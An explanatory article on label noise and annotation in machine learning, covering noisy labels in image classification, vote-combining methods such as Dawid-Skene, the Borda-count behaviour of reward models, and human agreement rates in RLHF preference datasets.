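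The proposed explanation is that random labels push the weights in all directions, so their effects mostly cancel within a batch, the group of examples averaged for each update. Correct labels are slightly more frequent, so their effects add up. In a simulation of an infinitely large batch, more noise did not reduce accuracy.

This tolerance takes a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. Including the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The square rule from the table predicts a factor of (51/11)², or about 21.5, because the correct label's lead over any wrong label fell from 1/11 to 1/51.

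The setups also differed. Zhang and colleagues gave each image one fixed label, which a network can memorize. Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images, labeling each correctly once and randomly every other time. No network can fit contradictory labels for the same image, so at best it learns their proportions. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because using new images for the random labels made essentially no difference in a smaller test.

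The order in which networks learn also helps to reconcile the results. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on datasets with 20% to 80% of the labels randomized. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell as they fitted the noise. The networks had first learned simple patterns shared by many images.

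Noise takes over later in training because the gradient from correct labels shrinks as the model learns the correct answers, while the gradient from wrong labels grows. Suppose 84% of labels are correct. Early in training, when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, correct labels contribute a gradient of total size 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42 and wrong labels contribute 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08. Once that probability reaches 0.95, correct labels contribute only 0.84 × 0.05 = 0.042 and wrong labels contribute 0.16 × 0.95 = 0.152. If the network could use only patterns that many images share, the wrong labels would just pull the probability back to 0.84. But a large network can also use details specific to one image to learn the wrong label for that image alone.

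Liu and colleagues observed both phases on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. The network first predicted the true label even for many mislabeled images, and later switched to the wrong labels. They also proved that a linear classifier goes through the same phases.

One remedy is early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out data peaks. Noisy held-out labels also work if the noise is symmetric, because such noise doesn't change which model is better, although it takes more labels to see the difference. Another remedy is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Arpit and colleagues found it the most effective of the methods they tested at limiting memorization without hurting accuracy on real data. Liu and colleagues instead add a term to the loss that keeps the model's predictions close to its earlier ones.

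Networks don't seem to learn a general rule from the labels they memorize. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had perfectly memorized the same random labels made substantially different predictions on new images.

### Errors that depend on the item

Rolnick and colleagues used wrong labels that could depend on the digit but never on the particular image. They also made some wrong labels more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for every correct one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one.

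Human annotators find some items harder or more misleading than others. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) calls this instance-dependent noise, in which each item x has its own error rate, ρ(x), and considers it more realistic than uniform noise. Such noise isn't always harmful. In the Bradley-Terry model, people make more mistakes when two answers are nearly equal, but the better answer always gets more than half the votes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) generated 300,000 preference labels this way, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless label. The scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more samples.

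A model learns the wrong answer to an item when the item's label error rate, ρ(x), exceeds one half. Suppose 16% of labels are wrong in each of two datasets. In the first, every item has an error rate of 16%, so annotators agree 73% of the time and enough labels reveal every true answer. In the second, annotators are always right on 80% of items but wrong four times out of five on the remaining 20%. They agree about 94% of the time, but a model trained on their labels gets a fifth of the items wrong.

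On those misleading items, the average training update is zero when the model gives the true answer a probability of 20%. More labels only bring the model closer to 20%. If the errors follow a visible feature such as length, with annotators preferring longer answers even when the added facts are false, the model can learn that preference and apply it to new items. Early stopping is unlikely to help, because networks learn simple patterns like "longer is better" first.

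Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, put this in a formula for labels that another language model supplies. If training uses N such labels and nothing else, the expected squared error of the gradient is

B² + σ²/N,

where σ² is the variance from one label to the next and B is the bias, meaning how far the average gradient is from the one that correct labels would give. The same algebra applies to people who share an error. If σ² is 1 and B is 0.1, the two terms are equal at 100 labels. At 10,000 labels the random part has fallen from 0.01 to 0.0001, but the bias still contributes 0.01.

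*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports an extreme case from robotics, in which people's preferences contradicted the programmed reward 60% and 55% of the time on two simulated manipulation tasks. With e above 0.5, the factor 1 − 2e is negative, so on average the labels favor the behavior with the lower reward. People may have been judging something the programmed reward doesn't measure, but either way, more of these labels won't help a model learn that reward.

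Labels can also contain the same errors the model makes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with automatic answer checkers, describes an experiment that replaced correct mathematics answers with the model's own wrong ones. Replacing 10% of the answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

When label noise varies by item, loss correction still works in principle, but *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) shows that it depends on the error rates for each item. These can't be estimated from a single label, or from several if the majority may be wrong.

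### Flipped labels in preference data

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how random label noise affects reward models by flipping labels in four public preference datasets. They trained four models, ranging from 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on each dataset. With 30% of the labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best accuracy. The lowest figure was 78.9%, for the Llama2-7B model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies.

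These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gets half of the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing achieves 71% of that. A model that keeps 90% of its best accuracy has fallen to 63% and lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

Confidence fell more clearly, with predicted probabilities clustering around 0.5, as the formula for symmetric flips predicts. At a flip rate of 0.3, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66, and the difference in reward between the answers shrinks from about 2.2 to 0.7. The answers keep the same order, so accuracy can stay the same. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.183 to 0.086 on one dataset, probably only because the noise offset some overconfidence. Shen and colleagues point out that a model that always predicts the average label can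 have zero calibration error.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeated the experiment on HH-RLHF and found the same split. One model's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels flipped, while the average difference in reward shrank steadily. Flipping 10% of labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points but reversed the model's preference on 11% of pairs. With half the labels flipped, the labels carried no information about which answer was better, but the model's scores still tracked answer length.

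*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and found that the type of labeling error mattered. Randomizing 25% of the labels reduced accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 0.843 to 0.804. Shifting ratings consistently along the scale made little difference because it left the order of the answers mostly intact, and accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846.

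Label noise can hurt the trained policy more than reward-model accuracy suggests. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained policies with DPO on summaries and dialogues, using a larger reward model as the source of true preferences. They measured how often each policy's output beat the starting model's. Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This steeper drop fits the table above, because the dataset stayed the same size while going from a flip rate of 0.3 to 0.4 quadruples the number of labels needed. At 45% noise, policies still beat the starting model more than half the time. Dropout, which had limited memorization in image classifiers, made these policies significantly worse.

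Gao and colleagues compared three types of label noise and found that they did similar harm when the noise rate was the same. One flipped labels at random, one made mistakes more likely on close pairs, and one added random error to each answer's score. None consistently favored a feature such as length, so the result doesn't cover errors that annotators share.

Many tests of noise-resistant methods have the same gap because they only show whether a method can handle random error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes random label flipping as the standard protocol and uses it to represent noisy, subjective or contradictory annotations.

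Some newer methods let the error rate vary between pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a pair's content and the relation between its answers to estimate the probability that its label was flipped. But it assumes that noise comes mostly from outside factors rather than errors in people's judgment, which leaves out many errors that annotators share.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected loss on each item into a clean part with weight 1 − ρ(x) and an erroneous part with weight ρ(x). Where ρ(x) is high, training mostly fits the errors. The paper's method compares each label with the model's predictions for similar texts and leaves out the labels that fit worst. This can remove an isolated wrong label, but if annotators made the same mistake on all the similar texts, the wrong labels are consistent with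 each other and the method is unlikely to drop them.

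## What does combining labels recover, and what does it lose?

A developer can collect several labels for each item and combine them before training, instead of correcting for noise during training. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote.

### Majority vote

Suppose three annotators label each item, each is right 84% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.84³ = 0.593, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.84² × 0.16 = 0.339, so the majority is right 93% of the time. With five annotators this rises to about 97%.

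Shared error limits the gain. Suppose each annotator is still right 84% of the time overall, but everyone makes the same mistake on 10% of items and all other errors are random:

| Annotators voting | All errors random | Same mistake on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 89.8% |
| 7 | 98.5% | 89.9% |

The last column never passes 90%, however many people vote. Voting recovers the most common label, which is the true label only where most of the pool is right. When most but not all annotators make the mistake, voting makes the labels on those items less accurate. For example, if 70% of the pool is wrong about an item, a single annotator gives the right answer 30% of the time, but a majority of five gives it only 16% of the time.

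On real data, voting can remove a good deal of noise. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers mark which German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. An expert then labeled 120 of them without seeing the workers' answers. The workers' kappa with each other was 0.47. The expert's kappa was 0.65 with individual workers and 0.73 with their majority vote. This comparison can't detect mistakes that the expert shares with the crowd.

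Majority vote is also the usual method. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that makers of labeled datasets used it in 34% of cases, and in 46% they did not clearly explain how they had settled disagreements.

### Estimating who is reliable

Counting every vote equally wastes information when some annotators are more accurate than others. If errors are independent and there are two equally common labels, the best weight for an annotator with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one annotator at 90% should outvote five at 60%.

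The difficulty is finding out how accurate each person is without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with clinical records, where nobody knew a patient's "true" response. Their algorithm estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, which is a table of how often that person gives each label to items of each true class. It works like this:

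1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each annotator gave each label to each class of item. These counts give the confusion matrices and the share of items in each class.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate how probable each true label is for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

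π_k × A₁(k, y₁) × A₂(k, y₂) × …,

where π_k is the share of items in class k, and A₁(k, y₁) is the probability that annotator 1 gives the observed label y₁ to an item of that class. Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed.

The content moderators in the earlier example each miss 40% of toxic comments but never flag a harmless one. A majority vote of three catches only 65% of toxic comments. With accurate confusion matrices, step 3 treats a single flag as proof, since nobody flags harmless comments, and catches 1 − 0.4³ = 94%.

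Agreement rates are what make it possible to estimate accuracy without an answer key. Take two labels and annotators who are equally accurate on both, and let s = 2p − 1 for an annotator with accuracy p. If errors are independent, two annotators agree with probability

(1 + s₁ × s₂) / 2.

Three annotators form three pairs, and the pairs' agreement rates let us solve for each annotator's accuracy if we also assume that annotators are usually right. For example, if the pairs agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of items, the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%. Without that assumption, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would fit equally well.

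*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the methods in a simulation with twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. With three labels per item and annotators who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, majority vote recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1%. Weighting votes by overall reliability hardly helped, because one weight per person can't represent different error rates for the two classes. Without adversarial annotators, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

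The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the move from majority voting to models like Dawid-Skene's a milestone. Few dataset makers seem to have made that move, since *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* found only two publications that used the Dawid-Skene algorithm.

### Shared errors look like reliability

When annotators share errors, the same calculation can badly misestimate their accuracy. Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, while Ben and Carl are right 60% of the time and always give the same answer. Ben and Carl each agree with Ana on 58% of items. From these agreement rates, the formula estimates Ben and Carl's accuracy at 100% and Ana's at 58%. The combined labels are then right 60% of the time, although Ana's alone are right 90% of the time. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) notes that without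 some assumption about how errors depend on each other, no combination of labelers is guaranteed to beat the most accurate one.

Adding more annotators doesn't necessarily help. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies language models used as judges, which often share training data and failure modes. It proves that a method that assumes the judges are independent can keep making errors on a fixed share of items as the number of judges goes to infinity, even if every judge is better than chance. In the paper's construction, judges lean moderately toward "no" on negative items. On positive items they agree much more strongly, usually on "yes" but sometimes on "no". A method that assumes independence treats a near-unanimous "no" as overwhelming evidence that the item is negative, when only positive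 items produce such strong agreement.

A method that models the dependence can learn this pattern and get almost every item right. When six language models judged relevance, toxicity and summaries, Balasubramanian and colleagues' best method for combining their labels was 90%, 79% and 68% accurate, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. But this works only because shared errors leave a recognizable pattern in the votes. If annotators agree on a mistake in the same way that they agree on the truth, no method can distinguish the two using the labels alone.

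### Training on single labels already takes a vote

A developer doesn't have to combine labels explicitly, because sampling from the trained model can do it. A model trained on the individual Paris votes learns to give the longer answer a probability of 0.7. Its sampling temperature controls how strongly it favors its most probable answers. At temperature 1, it picks the longer answer 70% of the time, as often as a randomly chosen annotator would. Samplers usually raise each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescale the results to sum to 1, so a temperature of 0.5 turns 70% into 84%. Near zero, the model picks the longer answer every time, as a majority vote among the people who produced the training data would.

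In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a vote can make a model better than everyone it learned from. They trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the next character in transcripts of human chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. None was given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate each model, they had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish set to three strengths.

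At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. They beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. At temperature 1, a perfectly trained model's play is a mixture of its teachers' play, so its average result on any set of positions is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best teacher's.

Low temperature helps because weak players often play reasonable moves until they blunder, and they don't all blunder in the same way, so the good move gets more votes than any single mistake. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature of the model capped at 1000 from 1 to 0.001, it chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time instead of 23%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 points per position on average, but some positions gained more than 5 points.

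The model capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its teachers' errors were not varied enough. They argue that a player rated 1000 may be like a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 isn't like a noisy player rated 2000. They measured the variety of moves in common positions and found less of it in the datasets with higher caps. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence, because they compared only three datasets, and skill and variety changed together. Varied moves are also not quite the same as independent errors. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

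Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising and distinguish it from two other ways for a model to outperform its sources. They simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about fictional people and places, then trained language models on the text and tested them on the facts:

- **Skill denoising** needs errors that differ between experts. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent random errors on the rest, the model still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The wrong answers were scattered, so 20% was usually enough for the right one to win.
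- **Skill selection** can work even when most people share a misconception, as long as experts write more about what they know. If nine people share a mistake and the only expert writes 20 times as much as each of them, the right answer makes up 20/29, or 69%, of the text. With enough experts who kept to their own subjects, models reached near-perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.
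- **Skill generalization** means combining facts that no single expert knows together. A model that had to link two experts' facts was right 34% of the time, against 20% for a simple shortcut. Writing out the intermediate step raised this to over 60%.

Skill selection, where people contribute mainly on topics they know, can overcome errors that most people share. It can happen when people choose what to write about, but ordinary annotation mostly prevents it because annotators usually label whatever they are assigned. An expert therefore gets no more votes on a specialist question than anyone else.

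### One score for people who want different things

The discussion so far assumes that each item has a correct answer. When annotators want different things, combining their labels means choosing between their preferences. Training a reward model on those labels involves this choice even if the developer hasn't considered it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing or which criteria they apply. They prove that when hidden context is present, standard training on comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that it beats another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible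 enough to assign any scores.

The idea behind the proof is short. If r is the reward and σ the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, the best fit makes each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins (ignoring a small regularization term):

sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(a preferred to b).

The left side increases with r(a), so an answer that wins more often on average must get a higher reward, regardless of which opponents it beats.

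Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But everyone prefers B to C, which gives B more wins overall:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.2 | −1.24 |

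The reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. A policy trained on these rewards will learn to give answer B.

Averaged over the three pairs, the reward model's choices match a random annotator 67% of the time, while two random annotators agree 68% of the time and the single-label ceiling is 73%. A reward model can therefore score below human agreement even with unlimited data, because of how the standard loss combines votes.

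B may be a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. But the result depends on details the developer may not have considered. Without C in the data, A would have won. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that real elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless answers and changes as developers collect data.

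Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Say 80% of users lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grant helps users by 1.2 points on average, but they vote against it four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use comparisons alone to rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data. Training does recover that ranking when hidden context acts like random noise, independent and equally spread across answers.

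Borda counts can also reward dishonesty. If the 60% group in the example falsely ranked B last, B's Borda count would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would win with 0.6.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found signs of the problem in HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs of replies on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful reply higher on 3.7% of these prompts. A model trained on both kinds of comparison, with no record of which was which, did so on 25.1%.

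Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of one number. Ranking answers by the low end of that distribution penalizes those that do badly on one of the criteria. The best version cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4%, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

### Keeping the disagreement

Soft labels preserve disagreement by recording the share of annotators who gave each answer. A majority label doesn't show whether the vote was five to zero or three to two, and training on it makes a model overconfident. If 70% of annotators favor one answer, a majority of five will choose it 84% of the time. A model trained on these majority labels therefore learns a probability of 84% instead of 70%, and the error grows as more annotators vote on each item.

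*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on all the labels with training on their majority. With m labels per item and a model that describes the labeling process correctly, training on every label shrinks the learned classifier's variance in proportion to 1/m, while training on majorities shrinks it only in proportion to about 1/√m. If the model describes the process wrongly, training on majorities does better, because extra labels still improve it at the slower rate but no longer help training on every label.

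They also tested both methods on photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels for each of 108 images. Using every label gave better accuracy and calibration. On the CIFAR-10 test images, with the later set of about 50 labels each, the methods hardly differed, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. Using every label did help on the 441 images that annotators disagreed about most.

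With few labels per item, soft labels may change a model's confidence more than its answers. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained classifiers on posts that three people had each labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. On posts that divided the annotators, accuracy was 57.9% with majority labels and 57.7% with soft labels. When the models misclassified posts that annotators had labeled either hateful or offensive, their average confidence was 0.710 with majority labels and 0.648 with soft labels. A model with a separate output for each annotator was less confident in such mistakes, at 0.495, but its accuracy on divisive posts was only 54.5%.

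Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the separate outputs into one prediction, which merges the annotators' judgments again. Lower confidence on mistakes doesn't prove better calibration, since a model that is less confident about everything would also be less confident on its mistakes. Soft labels also cost more because each item needs several labels, and three labels give a poor estimate of how annotators are split. If the pool is split 70 to 30, all three labels will match the more common answer about a third of the time.

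Soft labels show how many people disagree but not who they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) trains a model to predict how each annotator would label a new item. The developer chooses the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example half women and half men. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts each one's rating and combines the ratings. It repeats this with many juries to get a stable verdict.

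Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. Their model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version that knew only annotators' demographic groups was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The improvement over the ordinary classifier was especially large for Black annotators, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

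They also asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 usable designs changed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, and the changes tended to be on comments that annotators disagreed about. This shows that the choice of jury affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better.

Jury learning needs a record of who gave each label. If developers want to choose jurors by traits such as race, gender and politics, it needs those details too. A dataset may also have too few people from a particular group to fill its jury seats. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer choosing the jury could exclude a relevant group on purpose, or pick racist jurors and end up with a racist model.

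## How often do people agree on preference data, and have reward models passed that level?

Two people comparing the same pair of AI answers usually agree 60% to 80% of the time. Reward models had roughly matched that rate by 2022, and some newer language models used as judges have passed it. Published rates are hard to compare, though, because each paper compares different people and treats ties differently.

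The cleanest case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt and agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). By the earlier formula, the single-label ceiling is between 72.6% and 83.6%. OpenAI split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, holding out the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy.

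The reward models therefore predicted familiar labelers about as well as another labeler would. They predicted unfamiliar ones slightly worse, with room to improve by between 3 and 14 points of accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because labelers could rank two answers as equal, and OpenAI dropped those ties before training. If the 72.6% counts ties, agreement on the remaining pairs was probably higher.

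OpenAI chose these labelers with a screening test that partly measured agreement with its researchers. A second group, which didn't take the test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the first group did. Shared habits can raise agreement as easily as greater care can.

### What changes the agreement rate

Measured agreement depends heavily on how ties are counted. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions for testing chatbots, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) collected about 3,000 votes on it from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first part, two people agreed 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third possible answer, and 81% of the time when only votes for a winner counted. Some of that increase is due to chance agreement, which rises from a third to a half. Corrected for chance, agreement still rises from about 0.45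 to 0.62, because dropping ties removed a third of the comparisons, probably the closest ones.

GPT-4 matched a person 66% of the time with ties and 85% without, in both cases more often than people matched each other. On the second part, it was one point behind people with ties and three points ahead without them. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports the opposite result for the same benchmark, with people matching each other 82.7% of the time and GPT-4 matching them only 67.1%. The human figure is close to the 2023 rate without ties, while the GPT-4 figure is close to the 2023 rate with ties, so the comparison may mix rates that treat ties differently.

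Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI trained labelers to judge summaries as its researchers did. The labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, plus or minus four points. On summaries of news articles, labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The larger reward model agreed with them 66.5% of the time, despite being trained only on summaries of Reddit posts.

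*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced HH-RLHF, reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, even with ties and the weakest preferences left out. Anthropic had picked crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations with the model and had not filtered them by agreement. Its largest reward model, like Goldberg's formulas, did slightly better than the people it had learned from, agreeing with the researchers more often than the crowdworkers did on about 320 comparisons.

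Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer, but only 61.7% on which they preferred overall. People who agree on which answer is more helpful and which is safer can still prefer different answers if they weigh helpfulness and safety differently.

Some datasets leave out the pairs on which people disagreed. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators compare each pair on a six-step scale with no option for a tie. Agreement was 0.489, measured by a weighted kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. They then kept only the three most similar judgments per pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart or averaged out to no preference. This raised kappa to 0.878.

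Part of that increase comes from the filtering itself. If five people choose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three of them always agree, so keeping the three most similar votes would produce perfect agreement. The higher kappa describes only the labels kept after filtering, so it is a poor guide to how often two people agree.

The table puts these figures side by side. Blank cells mark missing figures.

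| Data | People compared | Ties and hard pairs | Agreement | Single-label ceiling | Model's match with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (2020) | Labelers | | 66.9% | 67–79% | 66.5% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Screened labelers | Ties allowed, but dropped for training | 72.6% | 73–84% | 72.4% familiar, 69.6% unfamiliar |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Researchers with crowdworkers | Ties and weakest preferences dropped | About 63% | At least 63% | 67–74% |
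| MT-Bench, first part (2023) | Mostly graduate students | Ties counted | 63% | 63–78% | 66% (GPT-4) |
| MT-Bench, first part (2023) | Mostly graduate students | Ties dropped | 81% | 81–89% | 85% (GPT-4) |
| Safe RLHF, overall preference (2023) | Crowdworkers | | 61.7% | 62–74% | |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness (2023) | Crowdworkers | | 69.0% | 69–81% | |
| HelpSteer2 (2025) | Three to five annotators per pair | No ties, contested pairs dropped later | Weighted kappa 0.49, then 0.88 | | |

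With ties as a third label, the upper limit of the range is (1 + √(6a − 2)) / 3, where a is agreement between two annotators from the same pool. This limit doesn't apply to HH-RLHF, where the available figure compares researchers with crowdworkers. The lower limit still holds. Researchers match the crowdworkers' labels 63% of the time, so a model could do at least that well.

Reward model accuracy also depends on the answers being compared, since better answers are harder to tell apart. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's reward model was right on 74% of pairs from its earliest assistant, 70% of pairs from an improved version, and 67% of pairs from models already trained with RLHF. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports that the accuracy of OpenAI's summarization reward models ranged from 57.4% to 67.5% for one model size on different parts of the data. On MT-Bench, GPT-4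 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were similarly good and almost always when one was much better. A reward model's accuracy can therefore fall below an agreement rate measured on earlier assistants' answers just because the assistants have improved.

More recent comparisons are mixed. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time, while a group of AI annotators matched the experts about 64% of the time. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses. OpenAI's o3 had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.583 with their average rating, while a typical worker had 0.320 with the average of the others. The 2026 AI image judge described earlier matched people about as well as they matched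 each other. These judges are general-purpose models following written instructions, so their results may not carry over to reward models trained on comparisons.

### How many preference labels are wrong?

Agreement rates can be used to estimate label noise. If every annotator has the same chance of departing from the usual answer on every pair, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate implies that about 16% of labels differ from the usual answer. HH-RLHF's 63% rate implies about 25%, if we treat researchers and crowdworkers as one pool.

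Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their scores. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average score was higher for the answer that the annotator had rejected, even though the models had trained on the annotators' labels. GPT-4 then relabeled a separate set of pairs. Its labels matched 95.6% of the 500 original labels that the reward models' scores supported most strongly, but only 16.4% of the 500 that the scores contradicted most strongly.

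Models trained on the same labels might also share their errors, so *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared HH-RLHF labels with the preferences of eight high-scoring reward models from other sources. For 7% of the labels, none of the eight agreed with the annotator, and for another 19%, only one to three did.

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a trained classifier finds implausible. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF.

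| How labels in HH-RLHF come into doubt | Share |
|---|---|
| 63% agreement, assuming equal error on every pair | 25% |
| Ten reward models trained on the data oppose the label on average | About 25% |
| At most three of eight outside reward models support the label | 26% |
| Cleanlab flags the label | 39% |

The first three estimates measure different things, so their closeness may be partly luck. Yeh and colleagues had three people reexamine a sample of pairs. Among labels that all eight models opposed and most of these people also reversed, 64% were clear mistakes. Where the three people disagreed with each other, only 2% were. Most of those disagreements came from taste, different criteria, or different standards for a good enough answer, so many of the doubtful labels are not errors.

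Some of the doubt may also come from pairs whose answers are similar. Shen and colleagues found that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be much more alike than those in a pair from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by language models.

Cleanlab also flagged 47.8% of labels in SHP, which pairs replies from Reddit, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. These are not direct error rates. A classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half the labels in a balanced dataset, so the SHP figure may mean only that the labels were hard to predict. This is more likely because Pan and colleagues' reward models score one answer at a time, while people's choice of an answer depends on what they compared it with.

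A low figure doesn't prove that labels are right, either, because all three model-based estimates can miss errors that people and models share.

### When better reward models stop scoring higher

If InstructGPT's labelers were equally noisy on every pair, 16.4% of labels would differ from the majority label. Measured against single labels, a reward model that picks the majority answer on 90% of pairs would then score 76.9%, one that picks it on 95% would score 80.2%, and a perfect one would score 83.6%. Separating the first two by two standard errors would take about 1,200 test pairs for each model, compared with 220 if the test used majority labels. Testing both models on the same pairs would reduce these numbers.

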